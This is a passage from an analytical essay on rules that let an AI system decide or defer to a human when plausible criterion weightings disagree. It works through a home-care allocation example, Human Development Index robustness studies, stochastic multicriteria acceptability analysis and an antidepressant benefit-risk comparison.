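When the system defers, it should also say which options are still open. Listing only the options that win at the most extreme weightings can miss some of them. Troffaes imagines bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. The chances of heads and tails act like weights on two criteria. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays the reverse, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. At 28 per cent the tails bet has the highest expected payoff, and at 70 per cent the heads bet does. The third bet is best only from 40 to about 67 per cent, so checking only the two ends would miss it.

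Comparing options two at a time can keep too many of them. Another of Troffaes's bets pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Each other bet has a lower expected payoff at some probability in the range, so none beats it across the whole range, and this method keeps it. But at every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff.

A *linear programme* avoids both errors. This is a standard calculation that finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. For each option x, the computer solves:

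maximise t, subject to V(x; w) − V(y; w) ≥ t for every rival y, with w in W

The answer t is x's lead over its closest rival under the weighting that suits x best. If t is zero or more, x is best or joint best under at least one weighting in W. For the applicants, t is 0.09 for A, 0.15 for B and about −0.23 for C. The official therefore chooses between A and B.

Decision analysts call an option that passes this check *potentially optimal*. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) gives conditions for potential optimality when the weights are known only through linear constraints, and *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* applies the idea to a nuclear plant siting study. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy for acting from rewards, *A Practical Guide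 to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term *convex hull* for the policies that maximise the weighted sum under at least one weighting. Designers of such systems therefore already know how to compute something close to this shortlist.

The shortlist may be too short. Suppose another applicant, E, scores 0.69 on need, 0.59 on benefit and 0.54 on waiting time, each 0.01 below the average of A's and B's scores. Under every weighting, E's total is 0.01 below the average of their totals, so the higher scorer of the two always beats E. The linear programme therefore returns −0.01 and E drops out. Yet E beats B under the need-heavy weighting, by 0.625 to 0.59, and beats A under the benefit-heavy one, by 0.595 to 0.53.

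An official convinced of a particular weighting in W has no reason to choose E, but one who doesn't know which weighting is right might well want an applicant who does respectably under all of them. Salo and Hämäläinen complain that stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which samples many weightings and records which option each one favours, can never recommend an option that does fairly well under every weighting but comes first under none. The bet that always pays 2.35 is such an option, and Troffaes's worst-case rule selects it.

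Benavoli and colleagues describe a model in which people with competing aims first find the options that no other option clearly beats, then choose among those by some secondary criterion, often with a little randomness. If the system did the first stage and the official did the second, E would stay on the list. The system could easily include such options with a note that no weighting in W puts them first.

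### How far the weights can move

So far the test gives only a yes or a no. It treats a verdict that flips at the slightest change of weights like one that flips only at the edge of W. Foster and colleagues propose a graded measure. It needs a starting weighting w₀, which in the home-care case can be equal weights. Let M be the winner's margin over a rival at w₀, and let K be the largest margin by which that rival leads anywhere in W. The robustness level is

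r = M / (M + K)

If the rival never leads, K is 0 and r is set at 1.

The formula comes from shrinking W towards w₀. Each weighting w in W moves to (1 − ε)w₀ + εw, keeping a share ε of its original distance from w₀. Because margins are weighted sums, the winner's margin at the moved weighting is (1 − ε)M plus ε times its margin at w. Its lowest value across W is (1 − ε)M − εK. This is at least zero when ε is at most M / (M + K), so r is the largest share of W's original size at which the verdict still holds everywhere.

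B's margin over A at equal weights is 0.033. If W contains all possible weightings, A's largest lead is 0.4, which occurs when need gets all the weight, and r is 0.033 / 0.433, or about 0.08. If each weight must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, W is a hexagon, A's largest lead is 0.09, and r is about 0.27. Shrinking the hexagon toward equal weights to 27 per cent of its width moves the corner (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to about (0.378, 0.297, 0.324), where A and B tie.

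In both cases, the weight on need has to reach about 0.38 to produce a tie. With all weightings allowed, the tie comes at about (0.385, 0.308, 0.308). The levels differ because r measures the distance to a tie as a fraction of W, and W is much smaller in the second case. The higher r there doesn't mean that B's lead is over three times as secure. Two values of r are comparable only if W and w₀ are the same.

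Within one W, two leads with the same margin can have different values of r. An applicant who scored 0.033 below B on every criterion would trail B at equal weights by as much as A does, but B's lead over that applicant would have an r of 1. Foster and colleagues found equal margins with different r among countries ranked by the Human Development Index.

A designer could loosen the unanimity rule by letting the system act whenever the winner's lowest r against any rival exceeds some threshold. The difficulty is choosing the starting weights, w₀. Foster and colleagues interpret 1 − ε as the confidence placed in those weights, but Seth and McGillivray object that it is hard in practice to say how much confidence that should be. If several weightings are permissible and none is special, the choice of w₀ is also arbitrary, and it affects the answer. Starting from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), A wins with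 M at 0.09 and K at 0.15, so r is 0.375, and A's win looks more robust than B's from equal weights. The measure can describe how stable a verdict is around weights that a programme has already adopted, but it can't help decide between A and B when the programme has adopted none.

### Wang's ensemble of reward models

Wang proposes building a unanimity rule into an AI agent. The agent would have several reward models, which score outcomes, and each would combine the same objectives with slightly different weights. Machine-learning engineers often have groups of models, called *ensembles*, vote to get a more accurate answer. Wang requires unanimity because the ensemble is meant to detect hard choices. If all the models rank the same option first, the agent prefers it. If each model gives two options the same total, the agent is indifferent between them. If the models disagree, the agent treats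 the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option usually leaves the disagreement in place, as the small-improvement test requires.

The models conflict only if each option is ahead on some objective and the weights vary enough to change which option scores highest. Wang describes the models as conflicting when the rewards for the options fall within a "neighbourhood" of each other, but closeness alone isn't enough. An option that is 0.001 worse on every objective scores lower under every model.

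Wang has not tested the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. Wang also distinguishes it from *robust optimisation*, a family of methods for choosing well when some inputs are uncertain. According to Wang, robust optimisation lets the weights vary over a continuous range, while the ensemble is a set of separate, precise weightings. Robust optimisation also assumes that a correct weighting exists but is unknown, while the ensemble assumes that no single weighting is correct, even when nothing is uncertain.

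The first of these differences matters less than it seems. If the reward models are all weighted sums of the same objectives, an option that wins under each of them also wins under every mixture of them, by the corner argument. An ensemble with only the need-heavy and benefit-heavy weightings would therefore permit action in exactly the same cases as a test of every weighting between them. The shortlist could still differ, because an option like Troffaes's third bet wins under a mixture without being any model's first choice. And if the models are neural networks that differ in more than their weights, agreement among them doesn't guarantee that intermediate models would agree.

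The second difference matters more in practice. A designer who believes that a correct weighting exists has a reason to hedge against getting it wrong, for example by choosing the option whose worst total is highest. Across the hexagon, A's worst total is 0.53 and B's is 0.59, so the system would give B the place without asking anyone. If no weighting is correct, there is no such mistake to hedge against, and choosing B needs a different justification. Wang nonetheless thinks that engineers could adapt techniques from robust optimisation, provided they distinguish the two assumptions.

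### Where unanimity goes wrong

The rule can make a system defer when the difference between applicants is negligible. Suppose B's only rival scores 0.504 on need, 0.796 on benefit and 0.599 on waiting time. Each difference between them is a hundredth of the difference between A and B. The corners still disagree, so the system defers, although neither applicant ever leads by more than 0.0015. No assessor can measure an older person's need to the third decimal place. The robustness level doesn't distinguish this case from the choice between A and B, because M and K have both shrunk by a factor of a hundred and r is still 0.27. Wang suggests concentrating on settings where an agent chooses neither very often nor very fast, which would limit the disruption from such deferrals but wouldn't make them more useful.

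A single extreme weighting can also make the system defer, however many of the other weightings favour the leading option. Adding weightings to W can only make the system defer more often. Applicant D has waited longest but has very little need or expected benefit, and comes first only when waiting time gets at least 80 per cent of the weight. If W contains every possible weighting, D still joins A and B on the shortlist. Salo and Hämäläinen observe that comparing options across a large set of weights seldom identifies a best one. They also warn that members of a group may push for whichever decision rule favours their preferred option, and recommend agreeing on the rules beforehand. The same advice applies to W, since someone could keep the system from acting by adding just one weighting.

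A wider set is safer in one respect, though. A verdict that holds throughout a wide W also holds throughout any smaller set inside it, so a system that acts on it won't have to reverse it when people later settle more of the trade-offs, but might if they decide that W was too narrow.

Finally, the rule depends only on which option is ahead under each weighting, not on what is at stake. The same scores might be used to decide who gets a phone call first this afternoon or who gets the only care place for a year. The system would defer in both cases, but it would also turn down C without involving anyone, because every weighting ranks C last. In the second case, C would go without care for a year based on three scores that nobody has checked. To have a person review every serious refusal, a programme needs a separate rule, because agreement among the weightings never triggers a review.

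## Choosing the weightings to test, and how often they disagree

Widening W can make a system defer more often but never less often, so whoever chooses W largely determines how often the system consults a person. In the home-care case, B wins under equal weights. If W also contains weightings that favour A, the system asks an official. Otherwise, it gives B the place.

### Upper and lower bounds

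One way to build W is to set a lowest weight α and a highest weight β for every criterion:

W = {w : α ≤ w_d ≤ β for every criterion d, and the weights sum to 1}

The designers then need agreement on the minimum and maximum weight any one criterion can have. Seth and McGillivray, who developed this method for composite indices, call that agreement their main assumption. They use the same bounds for every criterion unless there is a good reason to let some weights vary more than others.

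Because the weights sum to 1, one bound often implies another. If there are D criteria and every weight must be between α and β, no weight can exceed 1 − (D − 1)α or be less than 1 − (D − 1)β. For example, with three criteria and a maximum weight of 0.4, every weight must be at least 0.2, even if nobody meant to set a minimum.

Narrow bounds produce fewer deferrals than wide ones, and a small change in the bounds can determine whether the system defers. Suppose every weight in the home-care case must be at least 0.30. W then includes (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), under which A wins by 0.01, so the system defers. If the minimum is 0.31, B wins under every weighting in W and gets the place. An ethical argument about home care is unlikely to support a minimum of 0.31 but not 0.30.

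The bounds can also differ between criteria. Some weighting will satisfy them as long as each lower bound is no higher than its upper bound, the lower bounds add up to no more than 1, and the upper bounds add up to at least 1. A programme can fix one weight and vary the rest. Seth and McGillivray give the example of Mexico's official poverty measure, which assigns half the total weight to the monetary dimension. A government might be sure of that weight but unsure how to divide the remaining half among the other dimensions.

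### A ranking of the criteria

People who cannot agree on numbers may still agree on an order. If the criteria are numbered from most to least important, then

W = {w : w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_D ≥ 0, and the weights sum to 1}

Here someone has to rank the criteria by how much the swing from worst to best on each one matters. With three criteria, the corners of W are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

If everyone ranks need first, then benefit, then waiting time, A beats B by 0.4 at the first corner, ties at the second and loses by 0.033 at the third, so the system defers. If everyone instead ranks benefit first, then need, then waiting time, B wins at the first and third corners and ties at the second, so B gets the place.

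The two orders lead to different results because "at least as much as" includes equality, so every ranking allows equal weights. An option that loses under equal weights, as A does, therefore can't get a robust verdict from any ranking. To get a robust verdict for A, people who put need first would have to say how much more it counts. If they agreed that need counts at least 1.25 times as much as benefit, and benefit at least as much as waiting time, A would win or tie under every remaining weighting.

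Combining a ranking with bounds can make W smaller. Seth and McGillivray prove that when all n criteria share the same bounds, the combined set has at most n + 1 corners, so it is easy to check.

### A set around a starting weighting

If a programme has already adopted weights, the designers can test weightings near them. The shrinking that defines the robustness level r can also define W. Foster and colleagues take it from statistics and decision theory, where it is called *epsilon-contamination*, and apply it to the set of all possible weightings:

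W_ε = {(1 − ε)w₀ + εw : w is any weighting}

When ε is 0, W contains only w₀, and when ε is 1 it contains every weighting. *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons* (Athanassoglou, 2013) defines the same set by requiring each weight to keep at least a share 1 − ε of its starting value. If ε is 0.25 and three weights start equal, each can range from 0.25 to 0.5. If need instead starts at 0.6 and the other two at 0.2 each, the weight on need can range from 0.45 to 0.7 and the others from 0.15 to 0.4. The ranges are lopsided, since a weight that starts at 0.2 can double but can lose only a quarter of its value.

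The designers have to choose both w₀ and ε, and a larger ε makes the system defer more often. When the weights in w₀ are equal, this method is the same as setting a minimum weight. An ε of 0.07 corresponds to a minimum of 0.31, so B gets the place. An ε of 0.10 corresponds to a minimum of 0.30, so the system defers. If w₀ is instead the need-heavy weighting (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), an ε of 0.07 gives the place to A. A designer could therefore make a particular applicant win without a review by choosing a w₀ that favors that applicant and keeping ε small.

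### Weightings elicited from people

The designers can also ask the people with a stake in the decision. If K people give the weightings w¹ to wᴷ, W can be the set of all mixtures of their answers:

W = {λ₁w¹ + … + λ_K wᴷ : no λ is negative, and the λs sum to 1}

The system only has to check the K answers, because every corner of this set is one of them. Athanassoglou lists opinion polls, budget allocation and expert consultation among the usual ways to obtain weights.

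The hardest judgement is whose weightings to test. In an earlier version of their paper, Foster and colleagues call using individual or social norms to set weights "fundamentally flawed", because nothing settles whose norms to use. Testing many people's weightings avoids having to pick one person's, but someone still has to choose which people to ask. Averaging their answers would leave W with a single weighting, so the system would never defer.

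Using the lowest and highest weight that anyone gives each criterion as bounds may be simpler, but it adds combinations that nobody chose. Suppose a nurse gives the need-heavy weighting, a planner gives the benefit-heavy one, and a third person gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The ranges then allow (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), although the only person who puts half the weight on waiting time thinks need matters more than benefit. The system may then defer because of a view that none of the three holds.

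These methods work well together. A programme could survey people on which orders and ranges they support, turn the results into bounds, and publish them. That seems better than picking an ε, because a member of the public can more easily dispute a bound such as "waiting time should never count for more than half" than a value of ε.

### Why testing every weighting usually goes too far

If a designer tests every possible weighting to avoid all these judgements, the test will include weightings that put all the weight on one criterion. Seth and McGillivray object that this defeats the purpose of using several criteria.

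Requiring agreement under every possible weighting makes the weights irrelevant. One option beats another under every weighting only if it scores at least as well on every criterion, so the system would act only when one applicant matched or beat all the others on need, benefit and waiting time.

Foster and colleagues show that the full set's results don't depend on how the designers scale the scores, as long as a better performance always gets a higher score. This makes the full set a good test for ruling out options such as C, especially when nobody trusts the scales.

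With a narrower W, the scales matter, because a weight's meaning depends on where its scale begins and ends. Suppose the waiting-time scale runs from zero to two years and every weight must be at least 0.31. B then gets the place. The designers later extend the scale to four years to fit some very long waits. A's waiting score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and B's from 0.6 to 0.3, which halves B's lead on waiting time. A now wins by 0.0125 under the weights (0.38, 0.31, 0.31), while B still wins under equal weights. The system therefore defers, even though neither the applicants nor the written bounds have changed.

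To prevent this, the programme can define the bounds in terms of real trade-offs, such as how many months of waiting make up for a given difference in need. It can then recalculate the bounds on the weights whenever it changes a scale.

### The Human Development Index

The best measurements of how often verdicts change come from rankings of countries. Until 2009, the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) was a plain average of scores for health, education and income, so it had the same form as the home-care totals with equal weights. Foster and colleagues compared all 15,576 pairs of the 177 countries in the 2004 data.

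| Countries compared | Pairs whose order holds under every weighting | Pairs whose order holds when each weight is between 0.25 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 177 | 69.7% | about 92% |
| Top ten | 4 of 45 (9%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |

The last column corresponds to a robustness level r of at least 25 per cent. A system that allowed each weight to range from 0.25 to 0.5 would defer on about 8 per cent of choices between two countries drawn at random, and on 56 per cent if both came from the top ten.

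Most pairs in the full list are very unequal. Countries where people live long also tend to have better schooling and higher incomes, so the order of a typical pair does not depend on the weights. But the top ten all have totals between 0.947 and 0.965, and when two totals are that close, a country that is clearly ahead on one criterion has to be behind on another. Ireland's total, for example, is 0.006 higher than Canada's. Ireland leads by 0.020 on education and 0.036 on income but trails by 0.037 on health. Moving 0.05 of weight from each of education and income to health is enough to put Canada ahead.

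When a system has to pick one option, plausible weightings are more likely to disagree than the figure for all pairs suggests, because the verdict depends on how the winner compares with its closest rivals. Norway came first in 2004, but its lead over Iceland has an r of only 19.5 per cent. A system choosing the best of the 177 countries, with each weight allowed to vary between 0.25 and 0.5, would therefore defer, even though about 92 per cent of the pairs keep their order.

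Other HDI studies that Seth and McGillivray review support the same conclusion. Zheng and Zheng found that 7 of the 45 pairs among the top ten countries in the 2014 report kept their order under every weighting. Cherchye and colleagues varied the weights, the scaling of the scores and the method of combining them, and could reverse nearly 75 per cent of the comparisons in the 2002 data. This result is much less reassuring than the 69.7 per cent, which reflects changes in the weights alone.

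### Did countries improve?

Seth and McGillivray used the HDI to make a different comparison, between a country's well-being at the start and end of a period. They covered 123 countries from 1980 to 2013. The weights on health and education could each range from 0.1 to 0.7, and the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.9, though in practice income could not exceed 0.8 because the other two took up at least 0.2. These wide bounds allow one criterion to count for several times as much as the other two together.

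In the published version of Seth and McGillivray's 2016 working paper, all 123 countries had a higher HDI in 2013 than in 1980, and for 110 of them the improvement held under every weighting within the bounds. These figures don't support the statement in the working paper's abstract that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements over that period were not robust.

The two-thirds figure comes from a much harder test. Seth and McGillivray divided the years into six periods and counted the countries that improved robustly in every one. Only 33 of the 123 did, or 27 per cent. But a country could fail this test because of a single bad or ambiguous period. Across the six periods the article records 678 improvements, of which 569 were robust, or 84 per cent. (These figures are for the plain average. The geometric mean that replaced it in 2010 gives 36 countries instead of 33, and 111 instead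 of 110.)

Larger changes were more likely to be robust. Between 1980 and 1985, 78 of 111 improvements held under every weighting in W, a smaller share than over the full 33 years. In the short periods, health and education usually rose while income often fell, so whether the overall change counted as an improvement depended on the weights.

The harder test matters for systems that make repeated decisions, because even a low deferral rate per decision can mean that many people eventually have their cases referred to an official. Suppose a home-care system reviews each person's place every year and defers in a sixth of the reviews. If the reviews were independent, about two-thirds of people would have at least one deferred review within six years.

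### When the criteria agree

Foster and colleagues connect these results to *Kendall's tau* (τ), a standard measure of agreement. For two criteria, τ is the number of pairs of options they rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the criteria agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

With two criteria and no tied scores, an option wins under every weighting exactly when it leads on both. If p is the share of pairs for which this happens, then τ = p − (1 − p), and so

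p = (τ + 1) / 2

If the criteria are unrelated, τ is 0 and half of the pairs have a robust order. With more than two criteria, the formula gives only an upper limit, set by the two criteria that agree least. For the 2004 HDI the lowest τ is 0.55, so at most 78 per cent of pairs could keep the same order under every weighting, and 69.7 per cent did.

Foster and colleagues ran the same test on two other indices. The Environmental Performance Index, developed by Yale and Columbia universities with other bodies, comes in versions with two, six and ten criteria. The Index of Economic Freedom, from the Wall Street Journal and the Heritage Foundation, has ten. The last column of the table shows the share of pairs that would hold if the criteria were independent. This share halves with each added criterion.

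| Index | Criteria | Pairs whose order holds under every weighting | Share if criteria were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development, 2004 | 3 | 69.7% | 25% |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The HDI is the exception here. A designer who had read only about its 69.7 per cent figure would badly underestimate how often a system with ten criteria would defer under the full set of weightings.

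Adding criteria does not in itself cause more deferrals. Foster and colleagues prove that copying a criterion and dividing its weight between the copies changes nothing. The three environmental versions use the same underlying data, but the longer ones have fewer robust pairs because they separate measures that often disagree, which the shorter ones average together.

This lets designers reduce deferrals without changing W. If they merged need and expected benefit into a single "priority" score, the test would no longer show the conflict between A and B. But the formula for that score would contain a fixed, untested trade-off between need and benefit.

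A similar problem arises when designers drop a criterion because it conflicts with the others. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) report that one of the index's 78 indicators, a measure of how young a country's population is, has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index. They warn that such an indicator can make the ranking more sensitive to the weights, and suggest that the developers consider keeping it only as background information. That may be sensible for an index meant to summarise innovation. But removing a conflicting criterion from a deferral rule for statistical reasons would be a mistake, because the conflict may be the main reason to ask a person.

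The weights on criteria that agree least with the others need the most careful bounds. *How Robust Are the Legatum Prosperity Index Rankings?* (Erlikhman and Erlikhman) varied the weights on the twelve parts of an index covering 167 countries. Changing the weights on personal freedom and the natural environment moved countries' ranks the most, and both are among the parts least closely related to the overall score.

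The connection between agreement and robustness is weaker when W is narrower. Foster and colleagues construct four options and rearrange their scores so that the criteria agree more. The number of pairwise rankings that hold under every weighting rises from two to three, but the number that hold when ε is 0.4 falls from four to three. A designer can therefore use Kendall's tau to anticipate likely conflicts, but not as a substitute for running the test with the W that the system will use.

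### From rankings of countries to deferral rates

How often a system defers depends partly on what it has to decide. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, give an example of six job candidates scored on aptitude and experience. The candidates' full ranking holds only when the weight on aptitude is between about 0.47 and 0.48, but the top candidate beats everyone else on both criteria and so wins under every weighting. A system would therefore almost always defer if it had to publish the whole ranking, but never if it only had to hire one person.

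Different weightings also agree more often on which broad group an option belongs in than on how the options rank. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the digital resources available for the world's languages, uses six weights. When its developers multiplied each weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, 96.7 per cent of the 2,403 languages scoring between 0 and 10 stayed below 10. Under equal weights, 82.1 per cent did. But within the most sensitive band of scores, the order under equal weights had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the original. A home-care system that assigned people to four priority categories would probably defer less often than one that ranked the people within a category.

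The choice of W can matter as much as the type of decision. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Moderate changes to its six weights moved at most two jurisdictions into a different tier, but giving two of the categories 30 per cent each and the rest 10 per cent moved ten. The United Kingdom and the European Union stayed in the top two places throughout, so close competition at the top, as in the HDI, is common but not inevitable. The rank correlation was still 0.957 under the weighting that moved ten jurisdictions, so a high correlation for a whole ranking is a poor guide to how often a system that acts on individual places or tiers would defer.

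These studies give a designer good reason to expect more deferrals when W is wide, the leading options are close and the criteria conflict. They don't show how often a particular AI system would defer, because its options are not a sample of countries. People who apply for home care have already passed an eligibility check, which may remove the easy comparisons and leave cases like those in the HDI's top ten. Need and expected benefit may rise together among applicants, or the people in greatest need may be too ill to benefit much. The deferral rate could plausibly be 5 per cent in one district and 60 per cent in another under the same W.

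The programme can measure how often the rule would defer by running it on past cases. This requires only the recorded scores and a proposed W, and it would also show which criteria cause most of the conflicts. Narrowing W to match the number of deferrals to the number of officials available would misrepresent which weightings people consider reasonable. If the officials can handle only some of the cases, it is more honest to leave W as it is and set a separate threshold for which disagreements they see.

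## Measuring how much of the plausible range supports each option

If a programme wants its officials to see only disagreements above some threshold of seriousness, it needs a way to measure how serious each one is. One possible measure is the share of W that supports the leading option. The unanimity rule ignores that share, so it treats an even split between A and B the same as a case in which only a few extreme weightings favour D, the applicant who has waited longest.

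Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, proposed estimating the share with a method now usually called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. The method goes through the possible weightings and records which option ranks first under each. Nobody has to state a weighting at the outset, whereas most methods ask people for their weights and then calculate a winner.

### From random draws to shares

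The method repeats a short routine, typically about 10,000 times:

1. Draw a weighting at random from W.
2. If any scores are uncertain, draw a value for each from a probability distribution.
3. Work out every option's weighted sum and rank the options.
4. Add one to each option's count for the rank it took.

Dividing the counts by the number of rounds gives the shares.

*New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) describes the standard method for drawing weightings evenly. With three criteria, the computer picks two random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.45 and 0.60, and uses the gaps between 0, 0.45, 0.60 and 1 as weights. Under the resulting weighting, (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), A scores 0.665, B 0.585 and C 0.385, so this round counts as a first place for A. Picking three random numbers and dividing each by their total would instead bunch the weightings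 near the middle of the range.

Bounds on the weights require only small changes to the sampling. If each of the three weights must be at least 0.2, the computer divides the remaining 0.4 among them at random and adds each share to 0.2. If no weight may exceed 0.5 either, it discards the draws that break this limit, here 3 in 16.

In the home-care case, B comes first under 60 per cent of all possible weightings and A under 40 per cent. If each weight must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, B comes first under 70 per cent and A under 30 per cent. C never comes first. With three criteria and exact scores, these shares are areas on a diagram of W, which a designer could work out by hand. Sampling becomes useful when there are more criteria or the scores are uncertain.

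The number of rounds needed depends on the precision wanted. For a margin of error E with 95 per cent confidence, Tervonen gives

K = 1.96² / (4E²)

where K is the number of rounds. A margin of one percentage point takes 9,604 rounds, however many criteria there are. That is ample unless an option's share happens to fall very close to the threshold.

Sampling is less suited to proving unanimity. D comes first in 2.5 per cent of all possible weightings, so 100 rounds have about an 8 per cent chance of missing it. Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014) point out in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models* that even if one option beats another in every round, a weighting that was never drawn might reverse their order. A system that needs unanimity should check the corners of W instead.

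### Acceptability, central weights and confidence

The *rank acceptability index* of an option x for rank r is the share of draws in which x takes that rank. Written exactly, it is

bᵣ(x) = ∫ f(s) [ ∫ g(w) dw ] ds

Here f describes how likely each set of scores s is, and g describes how densely the method samples each weighting w. The inner integral covers only the weightings that put x at rank r when the scores are s. The simulation estimates this quantity by counting. The first rank matters most for a deferral rule, so "acceptability" without a rank will mean b₁.

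The *central weight vector* is the average of all the weightings drawn in the rounds that x won. In symbols,

c(x) = (1 / b₁(x)) ∫ f(s) [ ∫ w g(w) dw ] ds

with the inner integral now running over the weightings that put x first. If W contains every weighting, A's central weights are (0.567, 0.167, 0.267) and B's are (0.178, 0.444, 0.378). Someone who would choose A typically puts more than half the weight on need. Someone who would choose B typically puts less than a fifth there. Estimating these averages precisely takes more rounds for an option that seldom wins, because only the winning rounds contribute. Tervonen's formula divides K by b₁(x), so an option that wins 8 per cent of the time needs about 120,000 rounds for a margin of 0.01.

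The *confidence factor* holds the weights at c(x) and varies only the scores. It is the share of score draws in which x still comes first:

p(x) = the probability that V(x; c(x)) ≥ V(y; c(x)) for every rival y

Suppose A's expected benefit could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, with every value equally likely. A's acceptability over all weightings rises only from 40 to 41 per cent, and the confidence factors of both A and B are 1. A better estimate of A's benefit would therefore not change the choice of a typical supporter of either applicant. When an option's confidence factor is low, even people whose values favour it can't be sure it is the best one for them, and Tervonen recommends collecting more accurate data before choosing it.

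### Acting above a threshold

Under a deferral rule based on acceptability, the system acts on the leading option if its acceptability is at least some threshold θ, and otherwise asks a human. If θ is above 50 per cent, at most one option can qualify. Setting θ at 100 per cent is equivalent to the unanimity rule, except that sampling can miss rare weightings.

With a threshold of 65 per cent, the system defers on the choice between A and B if W contains every weighting, because only 60 per cent of the weightings support B. If each weight must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, 70 per cent support B and the system gives B the place. Narrowing W in this way would not let a system act under the unanimity rule, because A still wins at two corners of the smaller set.

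The threshold does remove one weakness of unanimity, because a member of the public who got one eccentric weighting added to W would no longer stop the system from acting. Adding D to the list of applicants takes 2.5 percentage points from B and leaves A's 40 per cent unchanged. D's support is too small to matter much, and Tervonen suggests ruling out an option with an acceptability below about 5 per cent.

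The rule also gives a sensible result when unanimity seems too strict. If everyone agrees that need matters at least as much as benefit, and benefit at least as much as waiting time, A wins under 92 per cent of the remaining weightings. B wins only when need gets little or no more weight than benefit, and never by more than 0.033. The system would defer if it required unanimity, but would give A the place under any threshold up to 92 per cent.

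Other applicants can distort the shares, much as two similar candidates can split the vote in an election. Suppose a further applicant, F, is nearly identical to B, scoring 0.5 on need, 0.79 on benefit and 0.61 on waiting time. B and F now divide the weightings that used to favour B. A ranks first under about 40 per cent of all weightings, B under 35 per cent and F under 26 per cent, although B still beats A under 60 per cent. When each weight must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, B's share drops from 70 per cent to about 39 per cent and the system stops acting, even though adding F gives no new information about how A compares with B.

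The *pairwise winning index* avoids part of this trouble. *Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information* (Vetschera, 2014) defines it as the probability that one option beats another, ignoring the rest. A system could require the leader to beat each rival under at least 65 per cent of the weightings. In the narrower set, B would pass that test against A but beats F under only half of the weightings. Neither index accounts for the size of a lead, so the system would still ask an official to decide between B and F, whose totals never differ by more than 0.003.

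With a threshold on first places, the system could also never choose E, the compromise applicant, because E doesn't come first under any weighting. Lahdelma and Salminen's *SMAA-2* (2001) extended the method to every rank to find good compromises that the original could miss. If only A, B, C and E had applied, E would come second under 92 per cent of weightings and third under the rest.

### Placebo, fluoxetine or venlafaxine

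A medical application shows how much the shares can move in a real decision. Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues (2011), in *A stochastic multicriteria model for evidence-based decision making in drug benefit-risk analysis*, compared two antidepressants, fluoxetine and venlafaxine, with a placebo. They used four criteria: the rate of response to treatment and the rates of three common adverse reactions. The figures came from a published clinical trial and were uncertain, so the simulation drew both weights and scores 10,000 times.

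The first analysis used no information about preferences, so every weighting of the four criteria was possible. In two further analyses, an expert ranked the criteria by importance, once for mild depression and once for severe depression. The last column shows what a system with a 65 per cent threshold would have done. The study did not test any deferral rule.

| Analysis | Placebo | Fluoxetine | Venlafaxine | With a 65% threshold |
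|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference information | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 | choose placebo |
| Expert's ranking, mild depression | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | choose placebo |
| Expert's ranking, severe depression | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 | ask a human |

All three rows use the same clinical evidence. A complete ranking of the four criteria leaves one twenty-fourth of the original weightings, because there are 24 possible orders. The ranking determines whether nearly all the remaining weightings favor one option or they split among three.

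The threshold is useful in severe depression. Placebo still has the highest acceptability there, but it ranks first in fewer than half the draws. A system that always took the option with the highest acceptability would have withheld both drugs from severely ill patients on that basis. A threshold of 80 per cent would also have made the system ask when it had no preference information. A threshold of 100 per cent would have made it ask even about mild depression, where fluoxetine ranked first in about one draw in a hundred. When scores are uncertain, a system that requires complete agreement will seldom be able to act.

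The confidence factors were 0.96 for placebo, 0.35 for fluoxetine and 0.48 for venlafaxine. Placebo was almost certainly the best option under weights typical of the people who would choose it, but fluoxetine came first in only 35 per cent of the score draws under weights typical of those who would choose fluoxetine. A doctor who received this case would therefore have to consider uncertain evidence as well as values, because the trial data were too imprecise to show which treatment best suited someone with those priorities.

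I would be wary of the 0.75 for placebo, which partly reflects how the analysts listed the criteria.

Uniform sampling gives each of the four criteria a quarter of the weight on average, so the three adverse reactions together get three quarters and the response to treatment gets one quarter. If the analysts had combined the adverse reactions into a single criterion, that criterion and the response to treatment would each have averaged half the weight, and the drugs would probably have done better.

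### What a share of weightings means

An acceptability of 70 per cent means that B ranks first in 70 per cent of the weightings a computer draws, not that B has a 70 per cent chance of being the right choice. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, an appraisal of the method's use in weighing the benefits and risks of drugs, calls the results simple to interpret "in terms of ranked probabilities", but those probabilities depend on how the computer draws the weightings.

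The 70 per cent figure is the chance that B is right only if there is a correct weighting and the computer samples from each region of W in proportion to the probability that the correct weighting lies there. Analysts usually sample uniformly because they don't know which weightings are more likely. Tervonen uses the uniform distribution to represent a total lack of preference information. But a lack of information doesn't single out one distribution, because what counts as uniform depends on how the designers describe the problem.

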